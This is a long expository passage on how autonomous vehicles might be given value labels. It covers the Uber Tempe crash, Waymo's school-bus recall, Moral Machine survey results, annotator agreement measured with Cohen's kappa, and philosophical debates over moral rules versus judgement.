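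Another method is to ask people for a score. For Waymo's 2025 dataset of 4,021 clips of rare situations, raters scored several possible paths for the car from 0 to 10. A low score can reflect everything a person dislikes about squeezing past a cyclist, including the unfairness, but it doesn't record the reasons. If one path scores 3 because it might cause a crash and another scores 3 because it is rude, a system trained on the scores gets the same number for both.

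*Reasoning traces* are short texts meant to preserve the reason for a driving decision by setting out the steps from what the car could observe to what it should do. Developers use them to train models that produce a text and a path together. The chip maker Nvidia built a set of traces for its Alpamayo-R1 model in 2025, and openly released a model of this kind in January 2026. Each trace names a driving decision and its causes, which must be visible before the decision so that the explanation doesn't rely on hindsight. People worked on some of the traces, and a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) generated many more.

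In the cyclist's case, a trace might list the solid line and the bicycle ahead as the causes of staying back. That leaves out why a bicycle should matter so much more than a wheelie bin. Annotators could write that down too, since traces are written in ordinary language.

Traces are partly an answer to Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), who doubted in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that a car could work out the right behaviour from examples. They pointed out that crashes are rare and no training set can cover every possibility. They also argued that a car which copies behaviour doesn't derive the values behind it, so it has no principles to apply to a new situation and can't justify what it does. Adding reasons to the data gives the car something to derive the values from. But the rare cases are still rare, and the written reasons may play no part in how the car drives.

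### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct those seconds. These are the main steps in its timeline.

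| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
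| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software never classified the object as a pedestrian. Changing the category did more harm than keeping a single wrong one would have done, because the software discarded the object's past positions each time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the sensors had been following the object across the road for three seconds, but the software treated it as a bicycle with no history and predicted that it would stay where it was.

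Without a history, the software based its prediction on the goal it assigned to the object's category. It normally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects, which had no goal, as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also had no explicit goal, but the software could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. An earlier NTSB document, quoted by KPBS (2019), stated more bluntly that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

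The car still had room to stop when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle. Based on the NTSB's figures, it was then about 50 m away, and the hardest braking the software allowed would have stopped it in a little over 40 m. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. The software then suppressed braking for another second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at about 63 km/h.

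The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

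A value label would probably not have saved the pedestrian, because "owed extra care" is hard to attach to something the software can't identify from one second to the next. Better handling of objects would apparently have been enough. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its category changed, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised a pedestrian at 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The newer software was also better at recognising her, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

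Values still affected the outcome through the design. Uber's engineers, by choice or oversight, provided goals for road users who follow the rules but none for someone crossing in the wrong place. They also accepted one second without braking in exchange for fewer false alarms. Someone who crosses illegally is still owed an attempt to stop. If the engineers had written that down as a requirement, they would have had a reason to test for it, even if the car's software had no concept of obligation.

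### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly stopped for such buses but set off again too early.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The company had programmed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It corrected the software in November so that keeping out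 of the way no longer took precedence over waiting.

"Priority vehicle" is nearly a value label, because it marks a vehicle that others should clear the road for. Drivers should usually do this for a school bus, but while it is letting children off, they should stay where they are. A second value label, "owed a wait", would have left the planner with two conflicting duties and no way to rank them. The correction supplied the ranking. A label for the state of the bus could show when that ranking applies, since the law already ties the duty to stop to lights and a stop arm that a camera can see.

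According to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo replied, in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle and that the car had kept a safe distance from the children. If the signals were out of sight, a perfect label for active signals wouldn't have helped. A person who sees children getting off a school bus knows to wait even without seeing the lights. The value label "owed a wait" fits that scene, but so does the purely factual label "passengers getting off".

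In another case, the wrong label came from a person. Waymo's cars can request help from a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such request, made in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. The question was the right one and needed only a correct answer about the bus's lights. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

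The problem continued after the November correction. Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop running cars while children were travelling to and from school. The district had listed 19 incidents by the time Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported 23 incidents in Austin by late January, some after the recall, and nine in Atlanta. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one more, on 25 March.

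On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was in place. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The inquiry was still open on 20 November, when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported two further recalls. One followed a collision at a junction, where a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. It is not yet clear why the bus incidents continued, and the wrong answer from Michigan shows that they may not all have had the same cause.

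A third investigation concerns a collision in which there was at first no visible child to label. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car. NHTSA noted that this happened near an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The child had minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h. The company's own model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h.

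That comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful driver might have slowed down earlier, on seeing double-parked cars outside a school in the morning. NHTSA is examining how the self-driving cars are meant to behave in such places. The useful label here describes the whole situation, which a label set made of boxes cannot record. "School drop-off" would work, because people can name that situation in advance and look up the times. "Extra care owed here" would be more useful in places nobody thought to list, such as a street where children are chasing an ice-cream van or a road outside a church as a funeral is leaving. If shapelessness is true, no list of such places can be complete without using value words.

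## Asking people which values are at stake on the road

Someone has to decide where a car should take extra care and which passes are unfair, and developers can ask other people instead of deciding alone. The answers are data, like the bounding boxes in nuScenes, but they depend much more on who answers and how the question is worded. Researchers have asked people to choose who dies in a hypothetical crash, had them rate drivers in ordinary traffic, and interviewed experts about a car stuck behind a cyclist.

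### Choosing who dies

The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly 40 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors to the site see a driverless car whose brakes have failed. It can stay on course or swerve, and either way it kills one group and spares another. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

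A session has 13 dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other 12 include two for each of six contrasts: sex, age, fitness, social status, number of lives, and humans against pets. The program also varies whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group survives if the car does nothing. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas. Because the features vary independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately by averaging over all the answers.

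The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. One group always dies, so visitors saved the younger group about three times in four. They also strongly preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer. They moderately preferred to save pedestrians who were crossing legally, and weakly preferred to save pedestrians over passengers and to stay on course.

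Almost half a million visitors answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their preferences, and no group defined by these traits reversed a preference. Countries differed more, and Awad and colleagues grouped 130 of them into three clusters by how similar their answers were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets, and a stronger preference for saving women and fit people.

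This is a lot of data, but it has the same limits as other trolley cases. It helps little with judging a close pass that will probably hurt nobody, and the site told visitors who everyone was and what would happen to them. Awad and colleagues admit that such certainty is technologically unrealistic. They also warn that visitors chose to take part, so policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word on what a society prefers.

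A click doesn't record a reason either. Someone who chooses to save a child may do so because children are less able to get out of the way, or because they have more of their lives ahead of them. The first reason also supports giving an 80-year-old on a bicycle plenty of room, but the second doesn't.

### Rating ordinary driving

Dario Cecchini, Veljko Dubljević and their colleagues at North Carolina State University wanted data on everyday decisions, such as whether to speed, run a red light or pull over for an ambulance. They started from the agent-deed-consequence model, in which people judge an action by the character or intentions of the person doing it, what the person does, and what happens as a result.

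*NCSU researchers ditch ‘trolley problem’ to help autonomous vehicles make moral decisions* (James, 2023) describes an experiment with seven driving scenes in virtual reality. In one scene, a parent is trying to get a child to school on time. In one version of it, a caring parent brakes at a yellow light and the child arrives on time. In another, an abusive parent runs a red light and causes an accident. The other six versions mix these features. Each participant watches one version of every scene and rates how moral the driver's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

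Comparing versions shows how much each feature matters. In an invented example, a caring parent who runs the red light gets an average rating of 5 if nothing happens and 3 if there is an accident. The decision is the same in both versions, so the two-point drop comes from the outcome. Because the researchers know what they changed, these ratings give some information about reasons, unlike the scores that raters gave to Waymo's clips, which don't show why a path is bad.

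The same design would suit the case of the driver squeezing past the cyclist. The deed is passing half a metre from his elbow. The driver might be a surgeon hurrying to an operation or a man who enjoys frightening cyclists, and the cyclist might ride on or hit the kerb and fall. A single label, "unfair to the cyclist", doesn't separate the driver's character, the deed and the outcome. But annotators working from a recording would usually see only the deed and the outcome. And if the driver is a program, it's unclear whose character they should judge. In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević extend the model to automated driving.

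When James wrote, the team had run only pilot tests. It planned to recruit thousands of participants and eventually use their ratings to develop algorithms for cars. In a later study, *Morality on the road* (2025), Michael Pflanzer, Cecchini, Dubljević and Sam Cacace applied the model to short descriptions of low-stakes traffic situations and surveyed professional philosophers.

Hiring philosophers to provide moral labels may have little advantage over asking the public. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that moral experts notoriously disagree, and they cite evidence that professional ethicists' intuitions are not markedly different from other people's.

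### Interviewing experts about a cyclist

*Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* (2026) comes closest to the case of the car behind the cyclist. In it, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. They first asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, fairness, comfort, efficiency and compliance with rules.

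They then showed the experts a video, which the 2025 preprint by Suryana and colleagues describes in full. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting. It comes up behind a cyclist going half its speed, on a road with solid double yellow lines that the car may not cross. There is no safe passing zone in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

Several experts thought the car should overtake, even across the lines. Only one, a specialist in the law, said explicitly that it should stay behind. But the experts gave safety as a reason for both choices. Some thought overtaking was risky, while others thought a car crawling behind a bicycle would disrupt traffic and cause other risks, or make the cyclist nervous. "Safer" is therefore a poor label for either choice unless the annotator specifies who is safer and compared with what.

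The experts were also asked to rank the wishes of three people. The cyclist wanted a safe amount of space, the passenger wanted to arrive on time, and the policymaker responsible for the double lines wanted to protect the public. One expert refused to rank them, saying that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter. The other 17 ranked them as follows.

| Whose wishes | First | Second | Third |
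|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

All 17 must have ranked the cyclist above the passenger, since nobody put the passenger first or the cyclist last. They disagreed about the line on the road, with ten ranking the policymaker above the passenger and seven doing the reverse. People like these might almost all label the cyclist "owed room" and still disagree about whether the car may cross the line to give him that room.

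Suryana and colleagues derive a rough order of priority from the interviews. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first, traffic rules matter but can give way, and comfort or speed count only if safety doesn't suffer. This order is useful because it comes with reasons, which the Moral Machine never collected. But the researchers interviewed only a few experts, nearly all from Western countries, and found them through their own contacts and referrals.

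Other experts could well have given a different order. One interviewee said that a Dutch cyclist will usually ride on unless a pedestrian clearly commits to stepping into the road, but that people in California might consider this improper or even immoral. If so, identical scenes recorded in Amsterdam and Los Angeles might need different value labels.

### Why people agree less about "unfair" than about "cyclist"

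An annotator can apply the label "cyclist" by looking at one region of an image, but to label the driver's action "unfair to the cyclist", they have to compare it with what he could have done instead. Squeezing past the cyclist is clearly unfair if waiting ten seconds would have brought the car to a straight stretch of road. It is less clearly unfair if a lorry was approaching fast from behind with no sign of slowing. The recording shows only what the driver did, so annotators have to imagine the alternatives, and they may imagine different ones.

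The label also depends on what the driver could know. An annotator who has watched the whole clip knows that nothing came round the bend, but the driver didn't know this when he pulled out. One annotator may call the manoeuvre harmless because of how it ended, while another calls it reckless because of what the driver could see. The PIE dataset avoided a similar problem by hiding from viewers whether the pedestrian crossed. Stopping the clip as the driver pulls out would hide the outcome, though annotators would still have to guess how much of the bend he could see.

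Even annotators who agree about all of this may weigh the cyclist's fright, the solid line and the delay to other drivers differently. More footage wouldn't resolve that disagreement, though it might well show whether a blurred shape is a bicycle.

*Cohen's kappa* is a common measure of agreement between two annotators. It compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance if each kept using each label at the same rate but ignored the clips. Suppose two annotators label each of 100 clips as "unfair to the cyclist" or not, with these results.

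| | Second says unfair | Second says not unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **First says unfair** | 20 | 15 |
| **First says not unfair** | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 70 clips, so the observed agreement is 0.70. Each of them says "unfair" 35 times and "not unfair" 65 times. By chance, they would both say "unfair" in 0.35 × 0.35 of the clips and both say "not unfair" in 0.65 × 0.65 of them, which adds up to 0.1225 + 0.4225 = 0.545. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

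κ = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These annotators' kappa is about one third, which is much weaker agreement than "70% agreement" suggests.

Rare labels are harder still, and "unfair" is probably a rare label for passes in ordinary traffic. Suppose both annotators say "unfair" to one clip and "not unfair" to 95, and disagree on the other four, with each calling two of them unfair. They now agree on 96% of the clips, but kappa is only about 0.31, because two people who almost always say "not unfair" will nearly always agree by chance. A developer who reported only the 96% would hide that the annotators disagreed about four of the five clips that either of them called unfair.

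Suryana and colleagues calculated kappa for their own coders, who sorted the experts' reasons into moral, strategic, tactical and operational ones. Two coders reached 0.77 when deciding whether a reason was moral. Agreement was only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons, which concern longer-term goals such as saving time, and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational reasons, which concern actions such as braking and steering. So moral categories are not always the hardest to apply. But a label like "unfair" requires deciding whether a moral reason is good enough, which is harder than recognising that the reason is moral.

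### Noise or information

A developer could settle the 30 disputed clips by asking a third annotator to break the ties. A system trained on the results would then learn the disputed labels as if they were as certain as the others. This does little harm if the disputes come from slips of attention. But if the annotators disagree because one cycles to work and the other has never ridden in traffic, what counts as unfair will depend on the habits of whoever happens to be the third annotator.

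The pattern of disagreement can help explain it. In the example, each annotator sees unfairness in 15 clips where the other sees none, so they are probably looking at different things or making a lot of mistakes. If the first annotator had labeled all 30 disputed clips "unfair" and the second had labeled none of them that way, the first might just be stricter.

Two simple checks can help a developer find out why annotators disagree. The developer could show them the same clips a month later. If an annotator keeps changing her answers, she is adding noise, which averaging several answers will reduce. The developer could also supply a missing fact, such as how far the driver could see. If the disagreement then disappears, the annotators were guessing differently about the scene. If each annotator's answers are consistent and they still disagree after learning the fact, they probably differ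 over values, and an average would hide this.

Suryana and colleagues had their coders discuss disagreements until they reached a consensus. They attributed most disagreements to ambiguous answers and overlapping categories, and discussion is a reasonable way to resolve those. They also note that disagreement can be a sign that a judgement is subjective, especially where human values are involved.

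When annotators continue to disagree, it seems better to keep their individual answers. "Seven of ten annotators called this unfair" is more informative than "unfair", and it would let a car avoid disputed manoeuvres whenever waiting does little harm. Recording something about the annotators would also help. In the Moral Machine, country made more difference to people's answers than sex or income, though for close passes, whether someone cycles might matter more than either.

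Some annotators may think that bicycles don't belong on the road and that overtaking a cyclist is never unfair. A developer can record how common this opinion is without endorsing it or letting it affect how the car drives. But the developer then needs a reason for excluding it, and that reason can't come from the survey.

### Preferences and values

Kim and colleagues turn this problem into a general objection. The word "values" can mean what people want or approve of, or it can mean ethical principles. A survey can measure the first but can't establish the second, because something isn't right just because most people approve of it. Kim and colleagues call inferring an "ought" from an "is" in this way the *naturalistic fallacy*.

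Kim and colleagues reject filling the gap with a general principle that machines ought to reflect people's actual preferences, because people often behave badly and whole societies have condoned slavery. They also point out that the Moral Machine didn't ask about race. If it had, and some visitors had valued a minority's lives less, a car that followed the results would have copied their prejudice. Leaving race out avoids this, but the decision to leave it out is an ethical choice that didn't come from a survey.

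The objection is sound, but survey data are still important. Kim and colleagues accept that applying principles requires facts, including facts about what people believe and value. Suppose a developer adopts the principle that a car shouldn't frighten people without good reason. The developer then needs to know which passes frighten cyclists, and the best way to find out is to ask cyclists. Their answers help the developer see where the principle applies, but don't justify it.

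Surveys are also evidence of what value words mean. A developer who wants to know how people use "reckless" almost has to ask them. But people who all use the word the same way could still be too lenient about speeding, and a system trained on their labels would be too lenient as well. Correcting public opinion would take reflection, and another survey would not be enough.

### Dilemmas as tests

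In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to using the answers to test machines. A *benchmark* is a dataset together with a way of scoring performance on it. On a benchmark built from the Moral Machine's data, a program scores well by choosing as most visitors did, so survey answers stand in for moral facts. LaCroix argues that moral dilemmas are especially unsuitable for benchmarks because philosophers design them to have no clear solution. Philosophers use them to find out which features of a case matter, by changing one feature at a time until people's intuitions change. Keeling defended trolley cases for much the same reason.

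There is a real risk that people will mistake opinions for moral facts. LaCroix notes that Awad described the original purpose of the Moral Machine as purely descriptive. Yet Awad, two of his co-authors and other researchers also proposed a voting-based system for ethical decisions that would use Moral Machine data. Researchers have since put similar dilemmas to language models, where it is just as tempting to call agreement with the majority "ethical".

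LaCroix complains that researchers often believe and report that they have measured how ethical a system is, when they have measured how closely it matches a group of people. He grants that if there are no objective moral facts, public acceptance is the best available standard and the Moral Machine measures it, but he says this misses his point. Calling the result "agreement with visitors to the site" would address much of his complaint.

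A different reply is that many moral questions on the road aren't dilemmas. Overtaking a cyclist on a blind bend because the driver behind is flashing his headlights is wrong, and hardly anyone who understands the situation would deny it. A test made of such cases could have right answers, and failing it would show a fault in the system. Harder cases, such as crossing a double line into an empty lane, would be more useful for learning which considerations people respond to. A developer would still need a reason to treat the agreed answers to the clear cases as correct, since wide agreement alone doesn't make them so.

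### Labels that a car may not use

Some preferences are ruled out no matter how many people share them. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving published 20 ethical rules. Under Rule 9, a car in an unavoidable accident must not choose between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

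Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the rule clashes with the strong preference for saving the young, but they don't conclude that the public's preference should prevail. They think a government that refuses to give children special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. This is useful to learn from a survey, even if no one programs the preference into a car.

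The objection from human rights goes further. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of its rights. A car that followed local preferences might put old people at greater risk in one country and children in another. Everyone in the disfavoured group would then be less likely to survive because of a decision made in advance, and a majority has no authority to vote away other people's protection. The people who answer an online survey may also be richer and keener on driverless cars than the people the cars would endanger.

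Courts may not accept surveys as a standard of care either. In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency* (2014), the UK Supreme Court said that testimony from ordinary people about what they would have done can't establish what the law's "reasonable man" would do. The court applies that standard itself, though it may need evidence about the circumstances. On this approach, a poll of drivers who think half a metre is plenty of room when passing a cyclist wouldn't show that a close pass was careful, but evidence of how cyclists react to close passes might still be relevant.

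These objections are strongest against labels that rank victims, and most value labels don't do that. Slowing down near a school because children may run out takes their age into account without sacrificing anyone else. Rule 9 doesn't prohibit this, because it covers unavoidable accidents. But a car designed to be careful around children can also end up ranking victims. If engineers make the penalty for hitting a child higher than the penalty for hitting an adult, the car will steer towards the adult in an unavoidable crash. They could avoid this by making the car drive more slowly and leave more room near children, while keeping the collision penalty the same for everyone.

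## Moral rules, and the judgement needed to apply them

An engineer can follow the German commission's Rule 9 by leaving age and sex out of the program that chooses between collisions. Taking extra care near children is harder to turn into an instruction, because the right amount of care depends on the street, the time of day and what the children are doing. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether better rules could replace this judgement, or whether some of morality always depends on it.

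### Two ways to decide about a solid line

*Rule-based reasoning* reaches a verdict by applying principles stated in advance. The reasoner takes a description of the case, in the terms the principles use, and checks whether the case meets a principle's conditions. The reasoner then gives a verdict and the rule behind it, so anyone with the same rules and description can check the result.

*Judgement-based reasoning* reaches a verdict without a complete rule. The reasoner starts with all the details of the case, picks out the ones that matter, and weighs them together. No list settles beforehand which details count, and the reasons for the verdict may not apply to the next case.

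Suppose the car and the cyclist have come round the bend onto a straight. The solid line continues, but the road is visibly empty for 400 m, far more than the car needs to pass the cyclist. The driver behind the car has begun to edge out, as if to overtake them both.

Under the rule "never cross a solid line", only the line matters, so the car stays behind the bicycle. A driver using her judgement might ask what the line is for. Road authorities usually paint one where drivers can't see far enough to overtake safely, but here she can see far enough. She crosses because that seems harmless, while waiting would leave the cyclist with an angry man about to pull out past two vehicles.

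She could be wrong. The line may continue along the straight because tractors come out of a farm entrance hidden by the hedge. Whoever painted the line may have known about the tractors, and a driver who obeys it benefits from that knowledge without having it herself.

Rules can also be too lenient. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, use the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. Taken literally, the ban keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs but may let in drones. The solid-line rule is also too strict here, because it forbids a wide, safe pass, and too lenient, because it allows the car to squeeze by within the lane.

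### Kant's regress

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that applying rules takes an ability that further rules can't supply. Anyone who applies a rule must decide whether the case falls under it. If they need a second rule to decide that, they will need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. At some point they have to see for themselves that the case fits. Kant called this ability judgement, and thought that people could practise it but not learn it from instructions. A doctor or a judge may know all the rules of their profession and still apply them badly.

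Somebody has to decide what counts as a solid line on the road. Traffic may have worn the paint into dashes, or a road crew may have laid temporary tape beside the old line. An engineer could add a rule that a worn line is solid if more than half the paint remains, but the car would then need a way to determine what counts as paint.

In one sense, a computer easily escapes the regress, because its circuits carry out instructions without needing another rule for how to do so. A neural network can also sort lines into solid and broken without any stated rule. So Kant was right that the application of rules has to end in something other than another rule, but it could be a mechanism much simpler than human judgement. Whether the mechanism sorts the worn line correctly is a separate question, and the answer may depend on why the line is there.

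### Uncodifiability, and writing in the exceptions

Aristotle had stronger doubts about moral rules than Kant, whose own ethics depends on principles. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is always correct. When a law goes wrong in an unusual case, a fair person decides as the lawmaker would have if he had known about the case. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

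*Uncodifiability* is the thesis that no finite set of rules captures what a morally good person would do in every case. McDowell developed it in *Virtue and Reason*. He argued that however carefully someone writes down her moral outlook, there will be cases where applying the rules mechanically strikes her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, since the rules may never have captured her outlook. Shapelessness, by contrast, is about which things a value word applies to.

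One reply is to write the exceptions into the rules, as Britain's Highway Code does for double white lines where the nearer line is solid. If necessary, and if the road is clear, drivers may cross the lines to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle going at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. The cyclist is going at 14 km/h, so on a British road with such lines, the car could legally pass him on the straight.

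But if he speeds up to 17 km/h, the exception no longer applies, although the risk has hardly changed. The car also has to decide when the road is "clear" and whether overtaking is "necessary". Engineers could add more conditions, but each would deal only with a problem somebody had noticed, and McDowell claims there will always be others.

He doesn't prove this but relies on readers finding it implausible that a code could capture an adult's whole moral outlook, and driving involves only a small part of that outlook. A code that went wrong once in ten million overtakes might be good enough for a car. People can also supply the judgement by correcting a rule after it fails, as Waymo did when its cars set off too early after stopping for school buses. But the car gets the first cases wrong, and somebody has to notice before the rule can be corrected.

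### Particularism and Ross's duties

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *particularism*, thinks moral judgement doesn't depend on principles at all. His main argument is that a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another, or make no difference. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if it turns out that he stole it from a library.

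Similarly, if the man behind wants to get past, that is normally a reason to let him. But if he is chasing the cyclist after an argument, his wanting to get past becomes a reason to stay in his way. A planner with a fixed bonus for letting faster traffic pass would help him catch the cyclist.

W. D. Ross had offered a more flexible kind of principle in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. Each holds other things equal, meaning it always counts, but a more pressing duty can outweigh it. When someone breaks a promise to save a life, the duty to keep the promise is outweighed but still counts, and he may owe an apology. This approach deals with many of McDowell's awkward cases without an endless list of exceptions.

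Dancy denies that a moral reason always counts the same way. A follower of Ross can answer that Dancy's examples use features that aren't basic. "Return what you borrow" may be a rough version of a duty to respect people's property, and when the borrowed book was stolen from a library, that duty favours the library. "Let faster traffic past" may come from the duty to help others, and helping a man attack a cyclist doesn't satisfy that duty. The dispute then depends on whether every reversal can be explained this way. Even if some can't, a principle can include the condition under which a reason disappears, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have pointed out. An example is "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it".

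Ross's theory still needs judgement because he gave no complete ranking of his duties. For conflicts between them, he quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. A programmer who encoded the duties would know which considerations matter but not how much weight to give each one. Some planners add a fixed ranking of rules, while coherence models weigh principles by how well they fit with other claims.

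### What drivers gain from rules

Rules can be worth following even where good judgement would do better. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) mentions four benefits of rules: they help people act consistently, coordinate with each other, catch those who take advantage, and save mental effort. A rule can provide these benefits only if it is neither too specific nor too general. For example, "cross the line behind this cyclist today" applies only once, and "drive well" gives drivers little help in deciding when to pull out.

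Coordination is especially valuable on the road. Suppose a self-driving car crosses solid lines only when it is safe. An oncoming driver who sees the car on his side doesn't know that it has enough time, so he may brake hard or swerve, which makes the manoeuvre less safe. The car's judgement has to allow for other people expecting it to follow the rule.

Rules also make it easier to hold someone accountable. A police officer can see that the line was solid and that the car crossed it. To assess whether crossing was harmless, investigators must find out what the car detected, what it predicted and how it weighed the results. They also need to know whether the same software will make the same choice in thousands of other cars. A bad rule will be repeated across a fleet too, but investigators can usually find it more easily than a flaw in how the software weighs outcomes.

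### Systems that neither follow stated rules nor judge

A planner trained on recordings of human drivers may contain no stated rule about solid lines. If it then crosses one to pass a bicycle, it isn't applying a stated rule, but it may not be using judgement either. If the drivers in the recordings mostly crossed solid lines to pass tractors, the planner might have learned to cross whenever something slow fills the view, even just before a bend. To use judgement, it would have to respond to what makes crossing acceptable, such as a clear view ahead.

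Awad and colleagues point out that systems built on stated rules may fail when the rules are too general for an unusual case, while systems that learn from examples may fail when a genuine exception looks very different from anything in their training data.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith denied that AI systems had judgement. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he called what they do *reckoning*, which means calculating with representations without being committed to whether the world is as represented. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes his definition of judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and appropriate to the situation. By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, and he thought a system with judgement would still have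 to care whether it was right.

The crash in Tempe illustrates part of what Smith meant. Uber's software kept changing how it classified Elaine Herzberg, but an attentive person would have known that the same thing was in the road throughout, and would have cared about not hitting it. Uber's engineers later got the software to keep track of an object when its classification changed, without making the car care about anything. So a system can acquire some of the abilities Smith associated with judgement while lacking the commitment he thought essential.

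Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that need judgement. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects that his standard for judgement is highly idealised, and Smith admitted that people often fall short of it. The man flashing his headlights has the capacity for judgement but is hardly using it. Pamuk's argument implies that to decide whether a human or a machine should drive, we would need to know not only that humans have this capacity, but also how often they use it well, what happens when they don't, and how their mistakes compare with the machine's.

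Pamuk also points out that Smith gives no way of telling which tasks need judgement. A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best overall results, might say that moral judgement is just working out those results. Pamuk concedes that her comparison of error rates may be an example of the calculating attitude Smith feared.

Her objection is convincing as an argument about whether to allow a car on the road, since a car that doesn't care about cyclists might still protect them better than people do. But it doesn't show that the car has judgement in Smith's sense, because people can fail to meet a standard without a machine meeting it.

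### Experiments on jumping the queue

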